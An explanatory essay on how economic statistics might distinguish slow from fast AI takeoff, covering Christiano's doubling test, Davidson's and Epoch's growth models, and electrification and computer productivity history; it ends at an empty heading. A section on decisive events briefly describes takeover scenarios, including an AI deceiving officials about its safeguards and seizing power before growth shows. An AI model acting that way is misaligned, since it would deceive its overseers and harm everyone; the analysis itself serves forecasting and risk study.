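# Economic signatures that would distinguish slow from fast AI takeoff

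## Slow takeoff, fast takeoff and gradual diffusion

AI "takeoff" is the transition from AI that has a modest influence on the world to AI that has an overwhelming one. Some researchers doubt it will happen, and those who expect it disagree about how long it will take. If machines come to do most of the work that people do now, production should grow much faster than it does today, and statistical agencies should eventually record the difference. Growth might speed up over several years before AI transforms the economy, or it might look ordinary until shortly before the change. AI could also spread over decades, as electricity and computers did, and add perhaps a percentage point to annual growth without any takeoff.

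The basic quantity here is output, the inflation-adjusted value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year. The usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP) for a country and gross world product for the world.

### The doubling test

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by their duration. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, these durations describe a change in capability, from human-level to superintelligent AI, and Bostrom's definition does not refer to the economy.

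In 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, proposed a way to distinguish slow from fast takeoff using economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles within a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Takeoff is fast if the first one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling is complete. A transition of a few years could therefore be "slow" by Christiano's definition and "moderate" by Bostrom's.

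If output grows at a steady annual rate g, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Time to double | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | a typical medium-run forecast for the United States |
| 3% | 23 years | recent growth of world output |
| 4.7% | 15 years | the fastest doubling of world output so far |
| 9% | 8 years | the eight-year doubling in Christiano's test |
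| 19% | 4 years | the doubling that defines slow takeoff |
| 30% | 2.6 years | a common threshold for explosive growth |
| 41% | 2 years | the two-year doubling in Christiano's test |
| 100% | 1 year | the one-year doubling |

Tom Davidson calculated the historical figures for his *Takeoff speeds report*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The world economy's fastest doubling took 15 years and ended in 1977, and its latest took 19 years and ended in 2019. A "slow" takeoff, which is slow only compared with a fast one, would thus mean four years of growth at about four times the fastest pace the world economy has ever sustained over a whole doubling.

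*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) counts growth as explosive when world output in a year is more than 30 percent above its highest level in any earlier year. Without the comparison to the earlier peak, an economy that collapsed in a disaster and then rebounded would also qualify.

Growth can rise over several years and still fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. If world output grew by 3, 3, 10, 30 and 100 percent in successive years, it would rise by only about 52 percent over the four years before the last one, so the takeoff would be fast. If it instead grew by 5, 10, 18, 25, 35, 50 and 100 percent, it would more than double over the four years ending with the fifth, two years before the one-year doubling was complete, so the takeoff would be slow. Even the first case would not require a sudden leap in technology. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*,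 a post on the forum LessWrong, also argues that gradual technical progress can produce an abrupt change in GDP.

Davidson also expresses the idea as a ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow, leaving a middle category that the original test lacks. His best guess was that the transition would have a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by ratios slightly below 2, though he gave a ratio above 8 more than a 20 percent chance.

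On Davidson's scale, the Industrial Revolution falls between slow and fast takeoff. The doublings that ended between 1500 and 1913 have ratios between 2 and 3, and every later one has a ratio below 2. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for any period in which the world economy had doubled without first doubling in four times as many years. It lists two, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Estimates of output that far back are sparse, and two cases are little evidence for estimating a probability, but a fast takeoff would have no precedent in the past five thousand years.

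### Where growth comes from

Output grows when people work more hours or produce more per hour. Output per hour worked, called labour productivity, can rise because workers have more equipment or because the same workers get more done with the same equipment. To isolate the second cause, economists subtract the contributions of growth in hours and capital from output growth. The remainder is growth in total factor productivity.

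A standard formula sets output equal to A × L^0.7 × K^0.3, where L is hours of labour, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and A is total factor productivity. If hours grow by 1 percent and capital by 3 percent, they contribute 0.7 and 0.9 percentage points to output growth. If output grows by 2.6 percent, subtracting those contributions leaves 1 percent growth in total factor productivity, while labour productivity (output per hour) grows by 1.6 percent. Installing AI chips adds to K, so labour productivity can rise for a time while total factor productivity does not grow.

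The same formula shows why some economists take explosive growth seriously. Ordinarily L grows with the population, and investment can do little to speed it up. Erdil and Besiroglu suppose that AI systems could substitute for workers, so that investment adds to L as well as K. From the price of computing hardware and a rough estimate of the human brain's computation, they estimate that the equivalent of one worker might cost about $15,000. With A held constant, an economy that saved a fifth of its output would then grow by more than 30 percent a year. The result depends heavily on that cost and on the assumption that the machines can do essentially everything that workers do. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and say that regulation and scarce inputs such as land and energy, among other things, could prevent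 it.

### Gradual diffusion

Economists call a technology general purpose if, like electricity, it keeps improving, finds uses in most industries and prompts further inventions. Such technologies have changed economies profoundly, but over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why they expect the same of AI. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word is not meant to play down AI's importance.

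Their argument is about the steps between a better AI model and a richer economy. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into products; in slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives the example of an AI code editor. People and firms then decide whether to adopt the products. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads, and it may require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws. Each step has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Hospitals cannot safely adopt a diagnostic tool until someone has tested it in real conditions, and much of the knowledge in an organisation is not written down in any document a machine could learn from.

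Narayanan and Kapoor argue that once a machine can do a task cheaply, the task loses value and people turn to work that machines cannot yet do. The set of economically valuable tasks therefore keeps shifting, and they think a vast part of the economy is unlikely to become automatable all at once.

The case for gradual diffusion does not depend on AI progress stalling. Some readers came round to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough is a reason to change one's mind about their view, because they expect slow effects even if AI improves quickly. If they are right, test scores and new models are weak evidence about whether diffusion will be gradual, and the evidence has to come from how AI is used and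 from the economy. The one development they name that would make them more likely to be wrong is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors.

The essay gives no growth rate, but economists have published several. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites, among others, the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.07 points a year to total factor productivity growth, and the OECD, which estimates that it will add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in countries highly exposed to AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts Acemoglu's work into an extra 0.12 points a year of output growth, which is higher because output also rises when firms add capital. The same paper compares this with a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former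 OpenAI researcher, that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more by the end of the decade. The two figures differ by a factor of about 250. A gap that wide should be easy to see once growth has changed, but it is difficult to tell which forecast is right in the years before.

### Capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff

Forecasts of timing can also differ because some people are predicting AI's capabilities and others its effect on the economy. Davidson distinguishes capabilities takeoff, the speed at which AI improves as it approaches and passes human ability, from impact takeoff, the speed at which its effects on the world grow.

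For capabilities, his main measure is the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned for doing it in 2020, so an hour of a surgeon's thinking counts for more than an hour of a clerk's. AI can "readily" automate a task if the necessary engineering and reorganisation of work would be profitable and an organisation that made them a priority could finish within a year. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. The measure does not depend on whether anyone has actually handed the work over to AI.

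Davidson measures the speed of economic impact by the time it takes growth in world output to rise from 5 percent to 20 percent, excluding growth that is only recovery from a war or disaster. The economy can change more slowly or more quickly than AI capabilities do. Regulators might let very capable systems be released only gradually, over decades, so that the economy took off slowly even though capabilities had taken off fast. Or rules might keep AI out of most workplaces until the systems were so advanced that the barriers all fell at once, and the economy would then change faster than the technology had.

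Physical limits further separate growth in AI capabilities from growth in output. In Davidson's growth model, an unlimited supply of machine thinking raises output only about fourfold if equipment and technology stay fixed, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as the bricks in a house. He also warns that output is a lagging indicator, so economic signs may appear long after dangerous capabilities. An AI company that used its best systems mainly to build better ones could go through much of a capabilities takeoff with few outsiders noticing.

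Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI experts and skilled forecasters about the American economy. One question assumed that by 2030 AI would surpass people in most cognitive and physical tasks, at human cost and reliability, which is close to the end of a capabilities takeoff. Even under that assumption, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5 percent a year in 2050. The 80 percent range was 1 to 7 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, and even at 7 percent a year output takes about ten years to double. Respondents disagreed about the long run mostly because they had different beliefs about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. So two people can agree on every benchmark result and still expect different paths for output. Slow and fast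 takeoff in Christiano's sense are claims about the economy, because his test measures impact.

### What makes an indicator a signature

A signature is a measurable pattern that is clearly more probable on one path than on another. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable an observation is, by dividing its probability under one hypothesis by its probability under another. A ratio of 1 should not shift belief between the two, and a ratio of 10 multiplies the odds in favor of the first hypothesis by ten.

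An indicator can be good evidence that a takeoff is coming without being evidence about its speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that spending on data centres doubles three years running. An observer judges that this had an 80 percent chance of happening under either a slow or a fast takeoff, and a 20 percent chance under gradual diffusion, so it was four times as likely under either takeoff. If the observer began with 60 percent on gradual diffusion and 20 percent on each takeoff, gradual diffusion falls to about 27 percent and each takeoff rises to about 36 percent. Slow and fast takeoff are still level because the spending was equally likely under both.

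Ordinary growth is evidence against a slow takeoff, but it may not help distinguish a fast takeoff from gradual diffusion, because output could look much the same under both until the fast takeoff begins. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects growth of about 5 percent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, with no boom beforehand. Suppose a year of normal growth has a 95 percent chance under both fast takeoff and gradual diffusion, and a 60 percent chance during the run-up to a slow takeoff. Each normal year then leaves the relative odds of the first two unchanged and lowers the odds of slow takeoff against either one by a factor of about 1.6. Five normal years lower those odds by a factor of about 10 if each year is independent evidence.

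The years are not really independent, however, because a takeoff hypothesis implies no probability for this year's growth unless it includes a start date. A slow takeoff that begins in 2045 is compatible with two more decades of normal statistics. Five years of normal statistics are strong evidence against a slow takeoff due to begin in that period, but very little evidence against a later one.

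## How much growth should appear before a slow or a fast takeoff

Christiano expects a slow takeoff. His basic argument is that worse versions of a technology are easier to build than better ones, so someone will have a somewhat weaker AI system before anyone has an extremely capable one. The weaker system will be useful enough that people pay for it and use it, so world output should grow faster before the strongest systems arrive.

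He thinks the first premise has a very good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. For the second, he appeals to incentives. If a company could raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone would have had good reason to raise half as much, train an AI that merely transformed the economy, and collect six months of enormous profits. He also expects deployment delays to shrink gradually, because organisations are slow to adopt today's AI and would be quick to adopt very powerful AI, so the systems in between should take an intermediate time.

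Christiano says the best counterexample he knows of to gradual AI progress is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. The two have similar brains, but only humans build power plants. He replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for an ability such as doing science, whereas developers will try to make AI useful at every stage.

In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that there is always some precursor but denied that it must have much effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost could, and it produced very little power. He knew of no cryptocurrency released a year before Bitcoin that had 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He thought the step from chimpanzee to human showed that a small change in design can make many kinds of work possible at once.

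Christiano expected the AI industry to be spending trillions of dollars before AI transformed the world. A small team can leap ahead in a field that others have neglected, but few easy leaps should remain in an industry of that size. Once AI contributes as much as people do in some field, he would expect its contribution to take roughly a year to double, not weeks. Historical analogies can't settle this, because each side can name technologies that fit its view. The two sides disagree about whether some kind of AI will be general enough to double the world economy but remain too limited for several years to do anything more drastic.

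### Decisive events without growth

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, doubts that output is the right measure. He cares about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but the two might require different AI capabilities and arrive after different delays. He thinks anyone who expects them to coincide has to explain why.

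AI might become able to seize power before it causes rapid economic growth, partly because new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to do many people's jobs for less than those people cost, while a single system that costs a million dollars a day might be enough to direct a political faction. Growth may also take longer than conquest. Companies have to design products, test them and build factories, whereas Hernán Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico. Rival powers might also keep their best AI to themselves, which could prevent rapid growth even after the technology for it existed. An AI with harmful goals might not have to conquer anything if it could persuade officials that its safeguards worked and that its critics were paranoid.

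Kokotajlo offers European colonialism as a precedent for a major shift in power that came before growth sped up. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and world growth picked up substantially only around 1850. A reader objected that growth was already unusual by 1700, since Britain's population had grown by about 0.14 percent a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39 percent a year from 1500 to 1700. Kokotajlo, who had already warned against relying heavily on the precedent, agreed that this weakened it.

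He also describes two scenarios in which output is a misleading signal. In one, robots and self-driving cars take years to reach customers while AI research advances quickly, and growth jumps from 3 percent a year to 300 percent without a period near 30 percent. People get plenty of warning from earlier AI products but none from growth. In the other, a human-level AI costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. It gets past its human opponents early but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. That takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, but the slow growth comes too late to be a warning.

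One objection is that AI has many more ways to make money than to seize power, so some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo answers that AI might have to automate about 30 percent of human tasks before world growth rose noticeably, and that AI that capable might also be able to do something irreversible. The 30 percent figure is only a guess, and his answer is weaker if automating a much smaller share would noticeably raise growth.

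Regulation could also keep capable AI from showing up in GDP figures. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* points out that governments might stop AI from changing housing or medicine, so the world could have very strong AI tools without everybody becoming rich. Yudkowsky gives the example of vaccines. Scientists can already design one in a day, but trials and approvals take far longer, so faster design would hardly affect output.

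*Heretical thoughts on AI* presents Eli Dourado's case that AI may do little for output. In a discussion of it, one reader noted that someone who accepts such arguments should expect less growth from gradual progress, and has no new reason to expect a sudden jump in capabilities.

### A small sector that keeps tripling

Growth can stay ordinary until late even if regulation does not hold AI back. The post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. If the AI part starts small and grows much faster than the rest, it barely affects the total until shortly before it dominates. Christiano replied with a simple version in which AI output triples every year and is added to human output.

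Suppose human output is 100 and grows by 2 percent a year, and AI output starts at 1. The table compares AI output that triples each year with AI output that grows tenfold each year.

| Year | AI output (tripling) | Growth of total output | AI output (tenfold) | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4% | 10 | 11% |
| 2 | 9 | 8% | 100 | 82% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 1,000 | 442% |
| 4 | 81 | 42% | 10,000 | 814% |
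| 5 | 243 | 87% | 100,000 | 890% |

Christiano's test allows a doubling to begin at any point in the year. If AI output a triples each year and human output h grows by 2%, total output a year later will be 3a + 1.02h, which is twice the present total when a = 0.98h. The first one-year doubling therefore begins when AI output has almost caught up with human output, about four and a quarter years after the start. Total output is then 215, up from 102 four years earlier. This is an increase by a factor of 2.12, so the takeoff narrowly counts as slow. If human output did not grow at all, the factor would be 1.98 and the takeoff would be fast.

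The same economy clearly fails the other half of Christiano's prediction, that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one. The first two-year doubling begins when AI output is only 14 percent of human output. Total output grows by about a third in the eight years before that, while doubling would require growth of about 9 percent a year.

If AI output grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is about 12 percent of human output. Total output has risen by only 21 percent over the preceding four years, and 8 points of that come from growth in human output. Annual statistics would show growth of 3 percent, 11 percent and 82 percent in successive years. This is a fast takeoff with one year of warning, even though AI output grew at a constant rate throughout.

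The simple sum probably makes takeoff look too fast, because it treats AI and people as separate producers. At present they mostly make each other more productive, so their combined output exceeds the sum of what each could produce alone, and growth should appear earlier. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 30 percent chance that one such effect, AI's trouble with long tasks, would by itself make takeoff clearly slow. Others think the effect hardly matters, because full automation has such large advantages over teams of people and AI.

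Christiano has become less confident of a slow takeoff over time. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In his reply to the post, he raised this to 40 or 50 percent, mostly in scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast. As a rule of thumb, he suggested that takeoff will very likely be slow by his test if AI revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars a year before AI transforms the world. If revenue reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, whether takeoff counts as slow will depend heavily on how one values speculative investment in AI.

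### Output in Davidson's model and in GATE

In his model for Open Philanthropy, Davidson tries to explain how fast AI's contribution grows instead of assuming a rate. He starts from "effective compute", the computation used to train the largest AI system, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. More effective compute lets AI perform a larger share of cognitive tasks. His best guess is that AI able to do all of them needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can readily do 20 percent.

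When AI takes over some tasks, people can concentrate on the others. In a simplified version of the model, if AI does a share x of all tasks at least as productively as people did, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). With a very large supply of AI workers and Davidson's best guess about how much the remaining tasks limit output, the factor can reach 1/(1 − x)³. Automating 20 percent of tasks would therefore raise output by 25 to 95 percent, and automating half would multiply it by two to eight.

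Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with different assumptions. The table gives the median doubling time of world output, and the equivalent annual growth rate, at four points before AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks.

| Years before full automation | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3% |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 9% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 169% |

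Growth is ordinary ten years ahead, but five years ahead it is already about twice as fast as in the world economy's fastest doubling so far. On a smooth curve through these four points, output rises by roughly 80 percent in the four years before the first one-year doubling, again close to Christiano's boundary and slightly on the fast side. The medians may come from different simulations, so the curve is only a rough guide to any single path.

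Davidson thinks these growth rates are too high because his model has no delay between developing AI and using it. With delays, he says, the time between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to world output and AI being able to kill everyone would be many years shorter than in the model, and "plausibly negative". He has estimated about a 15 percent chance that AI could disempower humanity before it adds even $3 trillion a year. His view on this point is close to Kokotajlo's, even though output in Davidson's own model accelerates years in advance.

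Faster technical progress also shortens the warning. *Takeoff speeds update* reruns the model with newer estimates, in which effective compute grows about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and full automation moves to around 2030. Developers would need ten years to increase effective compute 10,000-fold at a constant 2.5-fold a year, but less than four at 12-fold. If the median path in the table led to full automation in 2030, the world economy would have grown by about 9 percent in 2025, but it grew by about 3 percent. The gap could mean that full automation is further off than 2030, that delays in deployment are holding growth back, or that the acceleration is steeper than on the median path, and the growth figure alone isn't enough to tell which.

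A second model, *GATE* (2025), is from the research institute Epoch AI. In the model, investment pays for computing power and research, which let AI automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. A hypothetical planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. During automation, growth runs at 2 to 20 times its usual 3 percent, or about 6 to 60 percent a year, and the gains arrive over roughly a decade.

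Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, relate economic growth in the GATE model to the share of tasks that AI has automated. With the default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent when the share is around 50 to 70 percent. They then added three assumptions that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors don't know how much work AI will ever be able to automate, and displaced workers don't move to other tasks. Growth still reaches 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. So if GATE is roughly right, growth should be easy to notice well before full automation.

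How many years of warning this gives depends on how quickly the automated share rises. The technical paper for *GATE* (2025) explains that this speed depends mainly on the gap in computing power between partial and full automation, which Davidson had to guess. If the gap is small, AI takes on a large fraction of tasks soon after crossing a threshold, but if it is large, automation can take decades. GATE can therefore show what each assumption about the gap implies for output, but not which assumption is right.

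GATE's default settings give growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The figure is high partly because the model's planner immediately devotes about a fifth of world output to AI. GATE also omits regulation and the robots needed for physical work, which biases its growth estimates upward, and progress in technologies other than AI, which biases them downward. *On Not Feeling the AGI* argues that a model without regulatory, legal and social frictions can't help with the most interesting question, which is what to expect if no takeoff is under way. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own forecasts.

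Both models predict that growth will rise well before full automation, but they are not independent. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), both use the same method to estimate how much computation full automation requires, and both treat progress as crossing a gap between 20 percent and 100 percent automation. Neither allows for slow diffusion of AI through the economy. If that omission matters as much as Davidson suspects, both place the rise in growth too early.

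### What calm statistics imply

Ordinary growth can raise the probability of a fast takeoff by making a slow takeoff soon less likely. Suppose an observer starts by considering three hypotheses equally likely: gradual diffusion, a slow takeoff within about five years, and a fast takeoff within the same time. After a few years of calm data, the observer judges that such data had a 95 percent chance under gradual diffusion, 40 percent under an imminent slow takeoff, and 90 percent under an imminent fast one (these numbers are invented).

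| Hypothesis | Belief before | Chance of calm data | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual diffusion | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Imminent slow takeoff | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Imminent fast takeoff | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The calm data have lowered the total probability of an imminent takeoff from 67 to 58 percent but raised the probability of a fast one from 33 to 40 percent. If a takeoff does come soon, the chance that it will be fast has risen from 50 to 69 percent. The data are therefore only partly reassuring, because a fast takeoff would give less warning than a slow one.

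Fast takeoff becomes more probable only because slow takeoff becomes much less probable. The odds of fast takeoff relative to gradual diffusion stay the same, and an observer who had thought a fast takeoff very unlikely would still think so.

The result also depends on the assumed 40 percent chance of calm data under a slow takeoff, which in turn depends on how soon "imminent" is. In Davidson's model, the median growth rate is 9 percent five years before full automation, which would be hard to miss, but only 3 percent ten years before. If the observer used 70 percent instead of 40, the probability of a slow takeoff would fall only from 0.33 to 0.27.

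If the first one-year doubling begins in January 2029, a slow takeoff would require world output to double between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028. With growth of 3 percent in both 2025 and 2026, output would have to grow by about 37 percent in 2027 and again in 2028. If the one-year doubling begins in 2033 instead, the four-year doubling could start as late as 2029, so ordinary growth in 2025 and 2026 is only weak evidence against a slow takeoff.

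## Why electricity and computers raised productivity years late

Earlier technologies give another reason to expect ordinary growth while AI spreads. American factories began to use electric motors in the 1880s, but their productivity growth did not pick up until about 1920. Businesses bought computers for decades before national productivity growth rose in the mid-1990s. People who expect AI to spread gradually often cite these delays. Their relevance to AI depends on why the gains came late and whether the same causes would delay gains from AI.

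### One large motor, then many small ones

Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) uses reports by engineers and factory managers to trace how electricity replaced steam. In a typical nineteenth-century factory, a single steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and if a shaft broke, a whole room stopped work. Turning the shafts alone used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

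Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began to sell electric power. They replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The power could now come from a dam several miles away, but the factory floor did not change.

In the 1890s some firms divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a shorter shaft. This "group drive" let a firm run one department without running the others. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the saving came to less than 1 percent of the total.

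The larger gains came when each machine had its own small motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Managers could then place machines in the order of the work. With no shafts overhead, cranes could carry material anywhere in the building, and roofs and walls could be lighter. Machines ran at steadier speeds, and a breakdown stopped only one. The United States Government Printing Office added forty presses without enlarging its building.

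In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, wrote that manufacturers who had switched to electric drive told him output had often risen by 20 to 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. His evidence came from firms that had chosen to electrify and were willing to talk about it, so the average gain was probably smaller. Still, the reported gains were worth far more than the savings on coal. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as the old system.

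### The surge of the 1920s

The table shows Devine's figures for the electric share of the capacity that drove factory machinery, and growth rates calculated from his index of output per hour.

| Year | Electric share of capacity | Growth of output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 1.4% a year |
| 1909 | 25% | 1.3% a year |
| 1919 | 53% | 1.1% a year |
| 1929 | 78% | 5.6% a year |

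Electric motors' share of capacity rose from almost nothing to more than half in twenty years, but productivity growth did not increase. In the 1920s the share rose by another 25 points, slightly less than in the decade before, yet productivity grew about five times as fast. Tracking only the electric share would not have revealed this change.

The difference probably lay in how factories used their motors. Nobody recorded how many factories had switched to unit drive, so Devine inferred the timing from textbooks and engineers' debates. He concludes that unit drive became the usual method only after the First World War, and engineers were still debating the merits of group drive in 1926.

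World War I disrupted production, which makes 1919 an awkward starting year for measuring growth. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (Paul David and Gavin Wright, 1999) therefore compares trends that leave out the war years. Output per hour in manufacturing grew by 1.5 percent a year from 1899 to 1914 and by 5.1 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, so the acceleration was real. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries. Factories also needed less capital per unit of output, after decades of needing more, so firms were not simply giving each worker more equipment.

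In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), David found that growth in electric motor capacity statistically accounted for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity. The estimate rests on a correlation, so it could also reflect other changes that came with electrification, such as the assembly line. Ford had been open about how its line worked, and other manufacturers copied it during the same decade.

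Outside manufacturing the surge was much weaker. Over the decade, total factor productivity rose by 76 percent in manufacturing, but by only 14 percent in farming and 22 percent in the private economy as a whole, or about 2 percent a year. Even manufacturing output grew by only about 5 percent a year, because hours worked fell slightly. At that rate output takes 14 years to double. If AI followed the path of electricity, even a successful outcome would produce growth far too slow to pass either part of Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

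### What held factories back

The delay occurred partly because old factories still worked. A manufacturer with a sound building and a working steam engine would have had to write both off to get the full benefit of unit drive, and few were willing. Many added motors to what they had. New factories could be designed around electricity from the start, so the pace of change depended on how quickly firms built them, and investment was high in the 1920s. Some old plants lasted much longer, including a shoe factory in Maine that still ran its machines from a shaft in 1962.

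The lifetime of equipment strongly affects how quickly new plants replace old ones. If firms replace 5 percent of their plants each year, it takes between 13 and 14 years for half of all plants to be new. At 20 percent a year, it takes about three.

Power was also expensive or unavailable for many firms. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity, but by 1919 they bought the electricity for 57 percent of it. Steam turbines had made large power stations cheaper, and political changes had let utilities escape control by individual towns and build regional networks. According to David and Wright, electrification gained momentum only after the real price of electricity from utilities fell substantially between 1914 and 1917.

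The machines had to change too, because manufacturers had designed their tools to take power from a belt. In 1904 the engineer F. B. Duncan called for a complete redesign with only motors in mind, but a 1928 textbook still described building motors into machine tools as only a trend. Firms also needed someone to work out how to use the new equipment. The Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering and installation for free, because converting to electric motors did not by itself make a factory more productive.

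David and Wright think the labour market mattered as well. More than a million immigrants a year had come from Europe in the decade before 1914, until war and then new laws ended this. After 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to prices in general, was 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to save labour, keep workers longer and hire people who could learn a succession of routines. More young Americans were finishing high school, which made such workers easier to find.

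Britain offers a partial test of how much these conditions mattered. Its factories electrified later but caught up with American ones by the end of the 1930s, helped by a national grid built mostly between 1929 and 1933. Total factor productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6 percent a year before 1914 to 1.9 percent between 1924 and 1937. In American manufacturing, it rose from 0.7 percent to 5.3 percent in the 1920s. Electrification therefore raised growth in both countries, but much more in the United States. David and Wright attribute much of the American gain to management and schooling. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of those factors, because Britain was also losing export markets and had an overvalued currency in the 1920s.

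### Computers and the surge of 1995 to 2004

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this the productivity paradox. David's *Computer And Dynamo* (1989) used electrification as a guide and urged economists to consider a longer period. An observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about dynamos, which generate electric current.

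Computers were less widespread in 1987 than the remark suggests. David and Wright cite estimates that computers supplied only 0.56 percent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, about 5 percent in 1985, and 18 percent in 1992. By this measure, computers had spread about as far through the American economy in the late 1980s as electricity had through its factories around 1900.

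In growth accounting, the method economists use to isolate total factor productivity, an input's contribution to output growth is its growth rate multiplied by its share of national income. If computers earn 1 percent of national income and their stock grows by 20 percent in a year, they add only 0.2 percentage points to output growth. In 1994 Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, used this method to argue that there was little to explain, because computing equipment made up only about 2 percent of the capital stock, too little for even very fast growth in computing to have had a large effect.

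American output per hour had grown by about 1.5 percent a year since the mid-1970s, then grew by about 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004. In a 2000 paper, Oliner and Sichel found that productivity growth was about 1 percentage point higher in the second half of the 1990s than in the first. Businesses' use of more computers, software and communications equipment accounted for a little under half a point of the increase, and faster improvement in making computers and semiconductors for about another quarter of a point.

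A chip maker that produces better chips at the same cost raises national productivity even if its customers do nothing useful with them. But an insurer that buys computers and handles more claims per hour shows that computers are raising productivity outside the industry that makes them. If the whole acceleration had come from chip and computer makers, it would have been weak evidence that computers were changing the rest of the economy.

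In a 2002 paper, Kevin Stiroh compared industries and found that productivity growth sped up more in those that had invested most heavily in information technology. Almost all of the national acceleration came from industries that made the technology or used it intensively. The remaining industries, about a quarter of the total, contributed nothing on balance. This supports the view that industries gained from using the technology, although well-managed industries might both have bought more computers and improved for other reasons.

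The surge faded around 2004, and output per hour grew by only about 1.3 percent a year over the next decade. The economist John Fernald found that the slowdown began before the financial crisis and was concentrated in industries that made information technology or used it intensively. This suggests that much of the benefit from this technology was a one-time gain. Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh attributed part of the growth after 2000 to cost cutting by firms under pressure to restore profits, so computers may not explain all nine years of faster growth.

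### How regular is the pattern?

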